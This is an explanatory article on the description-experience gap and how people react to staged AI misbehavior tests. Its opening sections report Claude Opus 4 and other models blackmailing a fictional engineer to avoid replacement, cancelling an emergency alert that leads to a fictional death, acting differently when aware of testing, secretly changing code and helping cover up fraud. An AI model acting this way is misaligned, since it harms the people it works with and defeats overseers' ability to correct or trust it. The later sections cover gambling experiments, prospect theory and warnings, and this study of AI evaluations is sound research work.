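# The description-experience gap and public reactions to simulated AI misbehavior

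## What is a staged AI misbehavior test, and why might it move people less than real harm?

The description-experience gap is a difference between the choices people make when someone tells them the odds of a risk and those they make after watching its outcomes one at a time, even though the risk is the same. Psychologists have studied it mainly with small gambles for money. It may also matter for public opinion about artificial intelligence (AI), because people learn about some of the most alarming AI behavior by reading about experiments. In a staged test, researchers put an AI system in an invented situation, with no real victim, to see what it does. A real incident is one where an AI system affected people or organizations outside the experiment.

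### The blackmail test of Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a large language model. Such a model learns to produce text from very large amounts of existing text, and it can also operate software, such as an email account, if someone connects it. Anthropic published a system card with the release, which is a document describing how a developer tested a new model.

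In one set of tests, Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a company and gave it access to emails. The model could learn from the emails that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

When it had other options, Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Earlier models had the same preference. To elicit more extreme behavior, Anthropic designed the scenario to limit the model's options to blackmailing the engineer or accepting its replacement.

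It often used blackmail, threatening to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84 percent of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the old one's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values. Earlier models also used blackmail in this test, but less often.

The company, the engineer, the affair and the planned replacement were fictional, but the result drew interest because a commercial AI model actually wrote the threats. Anthropic added that the model nearly always described such actions openly, and that the behavior did not seem to carry over to more ordinary circumstances.

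A month later, Anthropic published a separate study of 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96 percent of runs, according to *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) in Fortune magazine. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. The technology news site VentureBeat gave a range of 65 to 96 percent for leading models. These figures are often confused with those in the system card, but Claude Opus 4's rates of 84 and 96 percent come from different experiments, and the later one is not a correction of the earlier one.

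The June study had the same narrow design as the May test. Its researchers wrote that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer more alternatives. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models took actions that led to a fictional executive's death, such as canceling an emergency alert. Anthropic itself called that setup "extremely contrived".

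Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original test, meaning that it never resorted to blackmail, according to Anthropic's May 2026 post *Teaching Claude why*. The longer technical version, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), links the earlier failures to the safety training for the Claude 4 models, nearly all of which consisted of chat with no tools to operate. When given an inbox and a threat, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in stories often do. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

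A score of zero doesn't show that a model will behave well outside the test, though. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on scenarios close to the test lowers its test score without improving its behavior in a separate set of audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and reached a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for misbehavior in other invented settings and found it in recent models from several developers, including secret changes to code and help with covering up fraud.

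### What the 84 percent measures

It is tempting to read "blackmails in 84 percent of runs" as "84 percent likely to blackmail". But the figure is a conditional probability, meaning the chance of one thing given that another has already happened. The chance of blackmail in ordinary use depends on two factors:

P(blackmail) = P(such a situation arises) × P(blackmail, given such a situation)

A full estimate would add up this product over every kind of situation in which blackmail could occur. The test gives evidence about the second factor for one kind of situation, but does not estimate the first.

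Suppose, for illustration, that one office task in ten million puts a model in a situation like the one in the test, and that the model then resorts to blackmail 84 percent of the time, as it did there. The chance of blackmail on any given task would be about one in twelve million, but a billion tasks would still produce about 84 cases. Even a correct reading of the test therefore does not settle whether anyone should be concerned.

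The second factor is uncertain too, because researchers often adjust a scenario until the model misbehaves. For *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, mostly at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), built 11 test environments in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended shutting it down. They report that their first versions typically produced no misbehavior, and that they had to modify the environments to get any. They then ran more than 600,000 trials on 23 models to learn which features of a situation make misbehavior more or less common. But they warn that it is unclear how well results from environments built this way carry over to more natural ones. A model might, for example, role-play more than usual in them.

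That would make the rate in a staged test overstate misbehavior in real use. The staged rate can also be too low, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it reasoned as if the situation were real. Lynch and colleagues cite later work in which some blackmail returned when researchers suppressed a newer model's internal signs of test awareness.

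It is hard to tell how much awareness of being tested distorts today's results. By Anthropic's scoring, this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for its recent model Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. In the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

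### Three differences in one comparison

The hypothesis is that staged misbehavior moves people less than lived harm, which is harm they have suffered or witnessed directly. Nobody lost anything in the blackmail test, and readers who learn that the designers left the model only two options have a reason to dismiss the result. But parts of the hypothesis may be wrong. The story includes an affair and a threat, which make it more vivid than most risk warnings. Experience also doesn't always lead people to give a risk more weight. In many gambling experiments, people who sample outcomes for themselves give rare ones less weight than people who are simply told the odds.

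Comparing reactions to a staged test and to real harm also involves three differences: how a person learns of an event, what the account of it contains, and whether the event was real or staged. Suppose a bookkeeper whose firm lost money to a caller with an AI-cloned voice is more alarmed than a man who read about the blackmail test. The reason may be that she took the call herself, while he only read about his case. It may be that she remembers the voice and knows the colleague who was blamed, while he skimmed a few lines about an unnamed engineer. Or it may be that her loss really happened, while the blackmail was staged.

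Whether an event is real and how people learn about it can easily vary separately. Someone who reads a newspaper feature about the bookkeeper learns about a real fraud secondhand in vivid detail, while someone who sees the same fraud as a row in a table of losses gets almost no detail. An employee who falls for a fake phishing email from her own security department experiences a staged event firsthand. Most people learn about the blackmail test, which was also staged, through a vivid account. If vivid detail strengthens reactions and staging weakens them, the two effects could partly cancel out, and no one could tell from a weak overall reaction which of them was present.

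To isolate the effect of one difference, a researcher has to hold the others constant. The cleanest way to study staging is to give everyone the same account of an AI system blackmailing an engineer, then tell a random half that it happened at a real company and the other half that researchers set it up. Comparing the bookkeeper with the breakfast reader cannot isolate the effect of staging, however many such pairs a researcher collects, because their situations also differ in other ways.

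It is also unclear how people should react. An invented engineer needs no sympathy or compensation, so it makes sense to feel less for him than for a real victim. But what the test revealed about the model does not depend on whether he existed. A sensible reader could feel nothing for the engineer and still become more wary of giving an AI system access to a company's email.

### Risk, and four ways of reacting to it

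Researchers who study decisions usually describe a risk by its possible outcomes and the probability of each, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). The expected value of a gamble is the sum of the sizes of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Say a firm lets an AI system pay its invoices, with a 1 percent chance each year of a mistake that costs $50,000. The expected loss is 0.01 × $50,000, or $500 a year. This is an average over many firms or many years, since in any one year a firm loses either $50,000 or nothing. Suppose the manager pays $700 a year for insurance against the mistake. She may believe that the chance is really 2 percent, which would make the expected loss $1,000. Or she may accept the 1 percent and pay $200 more than the expected loss because losing $50,000 would sink the firm. We can't tell which from her purchase alone, so expected value is more useful for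 comparing choices than for judging whether someone has chosen well.

Readers of the blackmail story know less than this manager, because nobody has told them how likely blackmail is in ordinary use or how much damage it would do. They have to estimate both themselves. Saying that the story "moved" them could mean at least four things.

People can react to AI misbehavior in four ways. The first is a change in judged likelihood, meaning how probable they now think it is that an AI system will blackmail someone. The wording of the question matters a great deal, since "someone, somewhere, within ten years" and "you, this year" invite very different answers. The second is worry, a feeling researchers usually measure by asking people how concerned or anxious they are. The third is policy support, such as agreement that the law should require independent tests before a company releases a new model.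 The fourth is a change in their own behavior, such as disconnecting the assistant from their inbox or no longer using it.

People's estimates of risk, their fear, their support for regulation and their use of AI can change separately. A person may think blackmail by an AI very unlikely and still dread it because the consequences would be so humiliating. Another may be quite sure that AI systems will do serious damage somewhere but not worry, expecting it to fall on others. Support for regulation could rise without any change in product use, because telling a pollster that one favors stricter rules is easy, while giving up a tool that saves an hour a day means losing that hour. Behavior can also change when beliefs and feelings don't, as when an office worker cuts off the assistant's email access because her employer ordered it.

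The hypothesis could therefore hold for one reaction and fail for another. Learning that researchers staged the blackmail might reduce people's worry without changing their support for mandatory testing, since a staged test is an example of what such a law would require. A survey can record only what people intend to do or remember doing, so measuring behavior requires checking whether they actually disconnected the assistant.

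## Do people weigh a risk they are told about differently from one they have sampled?

Gambling experiments avoid one weakness of surveys, because participants choose for real money and researchers can record what they do. The puzzle behind these experiments comes from ordinary life. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) opens with parents and doctors who disagree about a childhood vaccine. Parents who check an official website for side effects read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after the injection. The doctor knows the same figure but has also seen many vaccinated children go home well. At that rate, a doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93 percent chance of never having seen a seizure. So the doctor and the parents may weigh the risk differently even though they agree on the number.

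### A sure loss or a rare large one

To test this, Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa three problems each from a set of six. Each problem was a choice between two simple gambles. Half the students, the description group, read the possible outcomes and their probabilities on a computer screen. The other half, the experience group, saw only two buttons. Each click on a button was free and drew one outcome at random from that gamble. They could click in any order and as often as they liked before choosing which button to play for real. Students earned two cents per point, plus $4.50 for showing up.

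In one problem, students could accept a sure loss of 3 points or take a gamble with a 10 percent chance of losing 32 points and a 90 percent chance of losing nothing. The gamble's expected loss is 0.10 × 32 = 3.2 points, so the sure loss is slightly better on average. In the description group, 64 percent took the sure loss, compared with 28 percent in the experience group.

Most people who read about a one-in-ten chance of a large loss paid to avoid it, while most of those who had tried the gamble themselves were willing to risk it. People therefore gave the rare loss more weight when it was described to them than when they had experienced the gamble, contrary to the idea that experience moves people more.

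The full results show that the students who sampled weren't simply more willing to take risks. In each row of the table, the first option has the slightly higher expected value.

| First option | Second option | Rare event | Description group choosing first option | Experience group choosing first option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
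| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | Losing nothing | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

The experience group avoided the gamble more often than the description group when the rare event was a large win, and took it more often when the rare event was a large loss. Both times, they chose as if the rare event were less likely than it was. The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in every problem except the one with a 20 percent chance of winning 4. But only 25 students in each group faced each problem, so a different choice by one student would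 change a figure in the table by four points.

### Decision weights in prospect theory

The description group's choices were no surprise. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had published prospect theory in 1979 to explain how people choose between gambles when they know the odds. According to the theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of by its probability. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, a probability p gets the weight

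w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The parameter γ (gamma) controls how far the weights depart from the probabilities. If γ is 1, they are equal. If it is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight, and moderate and large ones too little. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a γ of 0.69 for losses. For a 1 percent chance of a loss, that gives

0.01^0.69 ≈ 0.0417 and 0.99^0.69 ≈ 0.9931

w(0.01) ≈ 0.0417 / (0.0417 + 0.9931)^(1/0.69) ≈ 0.0417 / 1.051 ≈ 0.040

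So people choose as if the 1 percent chance were about 4 percent. The exaggeration is greater for rarer losses. A 10 percent chance gets a weight of about 17 percent, less than double, while a 1 in 1,000 chance gets about 0.8 percent, about eight times the actual chance. A 90 percent chance, by contrast, gets a weight of only about 77 percent.

With a weight of 17 percent, the gamble in the 2004 problem looks like an average loss of 0.17 × 32 = 5.4 points, so accepting a sure loss of 3 to avoid it seems sensible. In prospect theory, the pain of a loss also grows more slowly than its size, but not by enough to change the answer here. The same overweighting may also explain why the manager paid $700 to insure against a 1 percent chance of losing $50,000. She may believe the 1 percent and be able to afford the loss, but give that chance a weight of about 4 percent, and so choose as if the expected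 loss were about 0.04 × $50,000 = $2,000.

Researchers infer decision weights from people's choices, so a weight is distinct from a belief about how likely something is. Someone who gives a 1 percent risk a weight of 4 percent may still answer "1 percent" if asked how likely it is. An experiment on choices therefore doesn't directly measure whether a risk changed what people think or how worried they are.

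### Three ways of giving people experience

Hertwig and colleagues used what researchers now call the sampling design, in which people explore for free and then make one choice that counts. Barron and Erev had found a similar pattern a year earlier with a partial-feedback design, in which every choice counts. Participants repeatedly choose between buttons and see only the gain or loss from the one they chose. In a full-feedback design, they also see what the other button would have paid.

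In Barron and Erev's study, 63 percent of participants chose an 80 percent chance of winning 4 over a sure 3. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same choice, only 20 percent took the gamble. But Barron and Erev's participants both experienced the outcomes and chose many times, and people who expect to play a gamble repeatedly have good reason to take it more often. Repetition may therefore have contributed to the gap. The sampling design removes the repetition, yet its results for the six problems were close to Barron and Erev's, with a correlation of 0.93. Hertwig and colleagues concluded that experience itself was responsible.

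Each design has a rough counterpart in how people get to know an AI system. An office worker who uses an assistant every day is in something like the partial-feedback design. She learns a little about the tool each time she gets work done with it, but she never finds out what another tool would have done. A company that tries an assistant on dummy files before buying it is sampling. Someone who gives every request to two assistants and compares the answers has full feedback.

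### The size of the gap

The 2004 figures turned out to be unusually large. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) collected the original data from studies that used the sampling design, covering more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people.

The simpler of two measures of the gap counts choices consistent with giving the rare event too much weight, either by picking the option with a rare good outcome or by avoiding the one with a rare bad outcome. On this measure, description and experience differed by an average of 9.7 percentage points. The other measure counts how often people choose as prospect theory predicts, and it gave a difference of 13.4 points. The direction of the difference also varied between studies, with 21 of 33 data sets showing the expected gap on the simpler measure.

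The size of the gap depends heavily on the options people are choosing between. When one option was risky and the other safe, as in the problem with the sure loss, the gap was about 20 points. When both were risky, it nearly disappeared on the simpler measure, although the paper's closing discussion gives an average of about 7.5 points. One reason is that two risky options can each contain a rare event, and neglecting both events changes the comparison little. The gap also grew as the rare event became rarer, but only in choices between a risky option and a safe one.

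He and Dai (2022), in *Context-dependent outcome expectation contributes to experience-based risky choice*, offer another reason. Someone who clicks a button eight times and gets 1 yuan every time doesn't know that it always pays 1 yuan. If the other button has occasionally paid 4, she may suspect that this one has a rare prize too. He and Dai told some participants in advance that one of the two buttons had only one outcome, without saying which. In the choice between a sure 1 yuan and a 20 percent chance of 4, the share who gambled rose from 22 to 41 percent. So part of what looks like neglect of the rare prize may be a mistaken hope that the safe button sometimes pays more. People who read a description don't have this hope, because they are told that the safe button always pays the same amount.

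Whether someone deciding to use an AI tool is choosing between a risky option and a safe one depends on the alternative. A firm that could do without an email assistant may see its choice as one between risk and safety. But if the alternative is a human assistant, who might also read private messages and misuse them, both options carry a rare risk. Based on the experiments, we would then expect a much smaller difference between people who have read about the risk and people who know the tool from using it.

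### Most people never see the rare event

The best-supported cause of the gap is that people who sample for themselves take few samples, and in a small sample a rare event usually turns up less often than its true probability implies, or not at all.

Suppose an AI system makes a serious fault in 1 session out of 1,000, independently each time, and a person uses it for 500 sessions. The chance that she gets through any one session without the fault is 0.999, so the chance that she gets through all of them is

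0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

Out of 1,000 such users, about 610 see no fault, 300 see exactly one and 90 see two or more. Their average of half a fault per person matches the true rate, but the system looks perfect to most of them, and seeing one fault makes it look twice as unreliable as it is. A user would need about 693 sessions to have an even chance of seeing the fault at least once, and about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance.

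The students in Haifa sampled far less than that. They typically clicked 15 times in a problem, or about seven times on each button. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10 percent chance of losing 32 has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the loss. Averaged over all six problems, 78 percent of the students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the larger collection of data that Wulff and colleagues analyzed, people drew a median of 20 times. In 36 percent of trials they missed at least one possible outcome, typically the rare one.

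The students' choices depended heavily on the outcomes they had seen. Of the 25 who sampled the gamble with the rare loss, 12 saw the loss less often than expected, and all 12 took the gamble. The other 13 saw it at least as often as expected, and only six of them gambled.

Those 13 students also came closest in the experiment to experiencing the harm. Seven of them, or 54 percent, took the sure loss, compared with 64 percent of the students who had only read a description. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance. Still, there is no sign that seeing the loss made students more cautious than reading about it did. It seems to have made them about as cautious as the description group.

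### Recent outcomes and frequent wins

Even someone who has seen a rare loss may give it little weight if it happened long ago. When Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into an earlier and a later half, the earlier half predicted 59 percent of the final choices and the later half 75 percent. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few draws, so this recency effect could make people neglect it even after taking a large sample.

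Later results were less consistent. Of 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, ten found a recency effect, nine found no effect of order and two found that earlier draws mattered more. Differences in study design may explain the mixed results, because in their own analysis the effect appeared when participants decided when to stop and vanished when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. Fading memory can't easily explain this difference, because the fixed samples tended to be longer and should have been harder to remember.

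A more likely explanation for recency is that people stop sampling when a run of outcomes has convinced them. Someone who samples until one button looks clearly better will end on draws that favor it, so her choice will agree with her latest draws even if she remembers all the earlier ones. But Wulff and colleagues point out that stopping this way can't by itself make people underweight rare events. Recency therefore looks like a weaker explanation for that underweighting than it did in 2004.

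The effect of a recent event can also change with time. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes a wavy pattern that earlier experiments found in people making repeated choices. For a few rounds after a rare event, they act as if it mattered less, most strongly about three rounds later. Their sensitivity to it then peaks around 12 to 15 rounds after the event and fades again.

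People may also count how often each option does better and pay little attention to the margin. *The impact of sampling bias on preferences for skewed distributions* (Vanunu and Newell, 2025) discusses a recent proposal of this kind, called the frequent winner effect. In the problem with the rare loss, the gamble loses nothing on nine draws out of ten, while the other button loses 3 points every time. A person who counts wins would choose the gamble whether the rare loss was 32 points or 3,200. The proposal is still debated, and Vanunu and Newell dispute the part about which gambles people prefer when neither option wins more often.

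### Does anything remain once the sample is accurate?

If small samples explain the whole gap, people may not weigh experienced risks differently from described ones. A student who never saw the loss of 32 points couldn't underweight it, because she didn't know it existed. In 2006 Fox and Hadar reanalyzed the Haifa data using the frequencies the students had seen instead of the true probabilities. Prospect theory's usual weights, which exaggerate small probabilities, then accounted reasonably well for the experience group's choices too.

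Wulff and colleagues argue that unrepresentative samples don't fully explain the gap. They picked out 3,681 trials in which people happened to see the outcomes about as often as the true probabilities implied. A gap remained, and it appeared in five of the six problems that had enough data to analyze separately. Experiments that force participants to take large or exactly representative samples also tend to find a gap, which averages about 15 points but ranges from 3.5 to 26. Some of these methods create other problems, though. For example, a person who has to watch 100 draws can't stop when she feels ready.

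Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tried to separate the possible causes in an experiment with 198 participants. Each gamble was a deck of cards in two colors, one for each outcome. One group read the percentage of each color. Another turned over all 40 cards one by one, knew that this was the whole deck, and could look at a record of every card while choosing. This group had the same information as the first, but in a different form.

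The researchers then changed one thing at a time. They took the record away from one group, who had to rely on memory. Another group kept the record, but nobody told them that they had seen the whole deck, so they were unsure of the true odds. A final group kept the record but saw only 18 cards, too few to match the deck exactly.

Across all groups, Cubitt and colleagues found a gap of 9.35 points, almost the same as the average in the meta-analysis. Samples in which the rare event appeared too seldom were the only cause that had a statistically significant effect on its own. When the researchers estimated decision weights, participants with accurate samples gave rare events too much weight, as did participants who read descriptions. There were signs of a smaller gap that didn't come from sampling, mainly when people had no record to look at and the rare event was good.

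This is strong evidence that small samples matter most, but with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect from something else. The gambles also involved only gains, so the worst outcome was winning nothing. Repeating the experiment with losses would tell us more about how people weigh rare harms.

More recently, *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices* (Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur, 2025) found the opposite gap. The researchers gave 219 students more than 100 choices between gambles. Students who sampled the outcomes made choices consistent with overweighting rare ones 55 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for those who read descriptions. When the researchers repeated the experiment online with 248 people, the two groups didn't differ significantly. The researchers attribute the difference from earlier results to larger samples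 and to a set of problems in which both options were usually risky.

They also estimated decision weights from the outcomes each person had actually seen. In the first experiment, γ was 0.81 for description and 0.62 for experience. With these values, the formula gives a 10 percent chance a weight of about 14 percent when people read about it and 18 percent when they have seen it happen 10 percent of the time. People thus gave more weight to a rare event they had seen than to one they had only read about. People can overweight the rare events in their own samples and still, as a group, seem to underweight the true risk, because so many of the samples contain no rare event.

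Published estimates of these weights conflict. Among the analyses that Wulff and colleagues list, 12 found that people underweight rare events they have experienced and 14 found that they overweight them. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in method, and some may arise because people aren't weighing probabilities at all. A person could choose the button with the higher average payout per click without estimating how likely the rare outcome is. Haines, Kvam and Turner (2023) noted that there was still no formal account of why the weights should differ.

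The order in which people see outcomes can also matter. In *The Experience-Experience Gap*, Rosenberg and Eldar (2025) had people watch coins come out of treasure chests, some of which mostly paid out while others mostly cost money. In one task, participants saw 30 outcomes from one chest before moving on to the next. In the other, they saw the same mix of outcomes, but with the chests in jumbled order.

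When the chests came one at a time, participants described the spread of outcomes quite accurately. They preferred steadier chests for gains and more variable ones for losses, as prospect theory predicts. When the chests were jumbled, their descriptions were much worse and their preferences reversed. Rosenberg and Eldar suggest that people need to learn the whole range of outcomes before they can weigh each one separately. The link was weak across individuals, with a correlation of 0.11, and the study concerns variability in general more than rare events. Still, it shows that two groups can experience the same outcomes and form opposite preferences.

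Researchers still often state the gap in its original form. For instance, *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice* (2026) repeats that people overweight rare events when they read the odds and underweight them when they choose from experience. This describes people's choices between a risky option and a safe one fairly well, but it is much more doubtful as an account of how the mind treats a rare event that a person has actually seen.

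### From small gambles to a report of a staged test

The gambling studies are the closest comparison for two people who have never been harmed by an AI system. One has read that such systems blackmail people under certain conditions. The other has read nothing about this and has used one for a year without trouble. If the pattern carries over, the first person will probably give the risk more weight, because the second has almost certainly never experienced blackmail. That would be true even if the risk were much greater than it is, since nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 10,000 from zero after several hundred uneventful sessions.

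The comparison fails because the weighting function needs a probability, and people who read about the blackmail test of Claude Opus 4 don't have one for ordinary use. They have only the 84 percent from the test, whereas a participant in the description group knows that the chance of losing 32 points is 10 percent.

The number the reader uses instead will matter far more than how she weights it. If she takes the 84 percent at face value, the formula gives a weight of about 71 percent. If she starts from the invented figure of one case in twelve million tasks, it gives about one in 76,000, which is far higher than the starting figure but still tiny. The formula is hardly reliable for chances that small, because Tversky and Kahneman fitted it to chances of 1 percent and above.

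A few experiments have tested what happens when people learn that an outcome is possible but not how likely it is. In two studies that He and Dai discuss, researchers let participants sample from buttons but also showed them every outcome each button could produce. The participants' choices moved toward those of people who had read a full description, and in one study this happened even when they had never drawn the rare outcome. Readers of a staged test similarly learn that an outcome is possible without learning its odds. He and Dai warn that the shift may have another cause, because the list of outcomes also showed participants that the safe button was safe. Reports of staged tests give no such assurance about the alternatives to an AI system.

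The stakes also differ. The worst outcome in the Haifa experiment cost a student 64 cents. Wulff and colleagues found that the gap was about as large whether or not participants received a bonus that depended on their choices, which is somewhat reassuring. But we can learn little from a bonus of a few dollars about how people weigh the exposure of an affair or the loss of a job. The Haifa students also could not dread an outcome, blame anyone for it or wonder whether the experimenter had exaggerated it.

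Many people also have both kinds of knowledge. Risk researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, whose work is described in *The Exploring Mind*, distinguish people who know a risk from description, from experience, from both or from neither. An office worker who reads about the blackmail test on her phone and then opens her AI assistant has both a description of rare misbehavior and a long record of safe use. How she weighs the warning against that record is a separate question. Experiments by Tiede and colleagues suggest that mixing the two kinds of knowledge can change the result. When participants chose between an option they had read about and one they had sampled, the gap disappeared, and they seemed to weigh both options in the same way.

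Finally, participants in the sampling design lose nothing when they draw a bad outcome. The 13 students who saw the 32-point loss about as often as expected, or more often, had only seen a number on a screen and could still decline the gamble. The bookkeeper whose firm was tricked by a cloned voice into making a payment learned about the risk when the money was lost.

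## What does a warning do to people who have long used something safely?

Unlike the bookkeeper, most people who read about the blackmail test have used AI for months or years without serious trouble.

In 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered its strongest kind of warning for cisapride, a stomach drug with about 5 million users. Use fell by 17 percent among new patients but rose by 2 percent among people who had taken it before. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), who cite these figures in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, note that such examples are only suggestive. The repeat patients may have differed from the new ones in other ways, such as already knowing that the drug worked for them. So the researchers ran experiments that randomly assigned people to get a warning early or late.

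### A warning before the first choice or after 50 safe ones

Students chose 100 times between two unmarked buttons. One always paid 10 cents, and the other paid 13 cents but had a 1 in 1,000 chance on each press of costing $15 instead. Before the first press, the early group read a warning with the odds of the $15 loss and an assurance that there was no other way to lose money. The late group read the same warning after 50 presses, with the added sentence "This has been true since the beginning of the game."

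Before their warning, the late group chose the risky button 84 percent of the time, which made sense because they had only seen it pay more. Over the last 50 presses, when everyone had read the warning, the late group chose it 19 percent more often than the early group. This seems to mean 19 percentage points, which would put the late group at about 63 percent and the early group at 44 percent. The late warning made people more careful, but they still took more risks than people who had known from the start.

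On its own, this result is weak. Barron and colleagues analyzed only 58 people, after removing four who had hit the $15 loss, and they report p < .10, which misses the usual standard of .05. If timing made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large nearly one time in ten.

The early group had also pressed the risky button less, so they had seen fewer of its 13-cent payouts and may not have learned how well it usually paid. To rule this out, the researchers in the second study showed everyone, after each press, what both buttons would have paid. The gap was larger this time. The late group chose the risky button 80 percent of the time and the early group 53 percent. In the third study, participants learned of any $15 loss only at the end, so the researchers didn't have to remove anyone. The late group chose the risky button 71 percent of the time and the early group 46 percent. Both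 differences were statistically significant.

In the fourth study, people only watched the outcomes of both buttons for the first 50 rounds, then began playing for money in round 51. This time the groups did not differ significantly, and even the early group chose the risky button 77 percent of the time. With 60 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect, but it suggests that an early warning works best when people read it just as they begin making decisions. Someone who reads about the blackmail test, watches her colleagues use an AI assistant for a year without trouble and only then tries one herself may benefit little from having read about it early.

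### First impressions and habit

Barron and colleagues found two reasons why the timing of the warning mattered. One, which they call the primacy effect, is that people gave the warning more weight in later choices if they had read it first. The other is the initial history effect. People who read the warning early pressed the safe button more often at first than people who read it late, and both groups tended to repeat their earlier choices. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant who had just pressed the risky button five times in a row had about an 87 percent chance of pressing it again. After five safe presses, the chance of pressing the risky button was about 20 percent.

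Immediately after the late warning, old habits accounted for almost 80 percent of the gap between the groups. By press 75 they accounted for at most 17 percent, because the late group had built up a newer record of choices. On average over the last 50 presses, primacy explained 71 to 90 percent of the gap, depending on how the researchers measured habit. These estimates come from a session that lasted at most half an hour, so they don't show how long a habit persists in someone who has opened the same app every morning for two years.

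*What influences the impact of warning labels in decisions from description-plus-experience*, by Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2017), casts some doubt on the timing effect. They too expected people with more experience to respond less to a warning label, but the amount of earlier experience made no difference, and the labels could even increase risk-taking. The evidence for a timing effect therefore comes largely from the first three studies by Barron and colleagues, which had fewer than 170 participants in total.

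### Was it a mistake to keep taking the risk?

An ideal Bayesian, meaning someone who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, would ignore the order in which the information arrived. Her final belief that the button is dangerous depends on a product:

P(danger | warning and safe presses) ∝ P(danger) × P(warning | danger) × P(safe presses | danger)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the order of the warning and the safe presses doesn't matter.

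Suppose a participant isn't sure whether to trust the experimenter. On the strength of the warning alone, she would think it 50 percent likely that the button has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss and 50 percent likely that it is harmless. If the warning is true, the chance of 50 safe presses in a row is

0.999^50 ≈ 0.951

If the button is harmless, the chance is 1. Taking both kinds of evidence into account, she should believe the warning with a probability of

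0.951 / (0.951 + 1) ≈ 0.49

Her 50 safe presses should lower her belief only from 50 to 49 percent, whether she made them before or after reading the warning. If she trusts the warning completely, they should have no effect, because she already knows the odds.

Yet it doesn't follow that the late group chose badly. The risky button's expected value was

0.999 × 13 − 0.001 × 1,500 ≈ 11.5 cents

That is about 15 percent more than the safe button paid. Someone who pressed the risky button for all of the last 50 rounds had about a 95 percent chance of earning $6.50 instead of $5, and about a 5 percent chance of losing $15 at least once. A student who could easily afford to lose $15 had good reason to take that risk.

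In the fifth study, fifty participants read full descriptions of both buttons before choosing. When they had to pick one button for all 100 plays, only 28 percent picked the risky one. Others could divide the plays between the buttons, and they gave the risky one 24 percent on average. Barron and colleagues conclude that an early warning moves people toward the amount of risk they actually want. That seems reasonable, but people who read the odds often overweight a rare loss, so their choices aren't a perfect guide to what they want either. The inconsistency is easier to criticize, because both groups in the second study had the same information and the same choice, and the order alone seems to have changed what they did.

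### When more information leads to more risk

In *Warning*, a paper in the Journal of Behavioral Decision Making, Erev, Aharonov Majar and colleagues (2026) explain how a warning might lead people to take more risks. Their model starts from three observations. A warning draws attention to the behavior it is supposed to prevent. That behavior is often rewarding, as texting while driving usually is. And people who learn from experience give too little weight to rare outcomes.

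As a hypothetical example, suppose 10 percent of office workers would think of connecting an AI assistant to their inbox, and 60 percent of those would go ahead, which is 6 percent of all workers. Now suppose a news story about blackmail leads 80 percent to consider the idea, but only 20 percent of those go ahead, which is 16 percent of all workers. More people connect the assistant after the story because many more consider it, even though the story makes the idea much less attractive.

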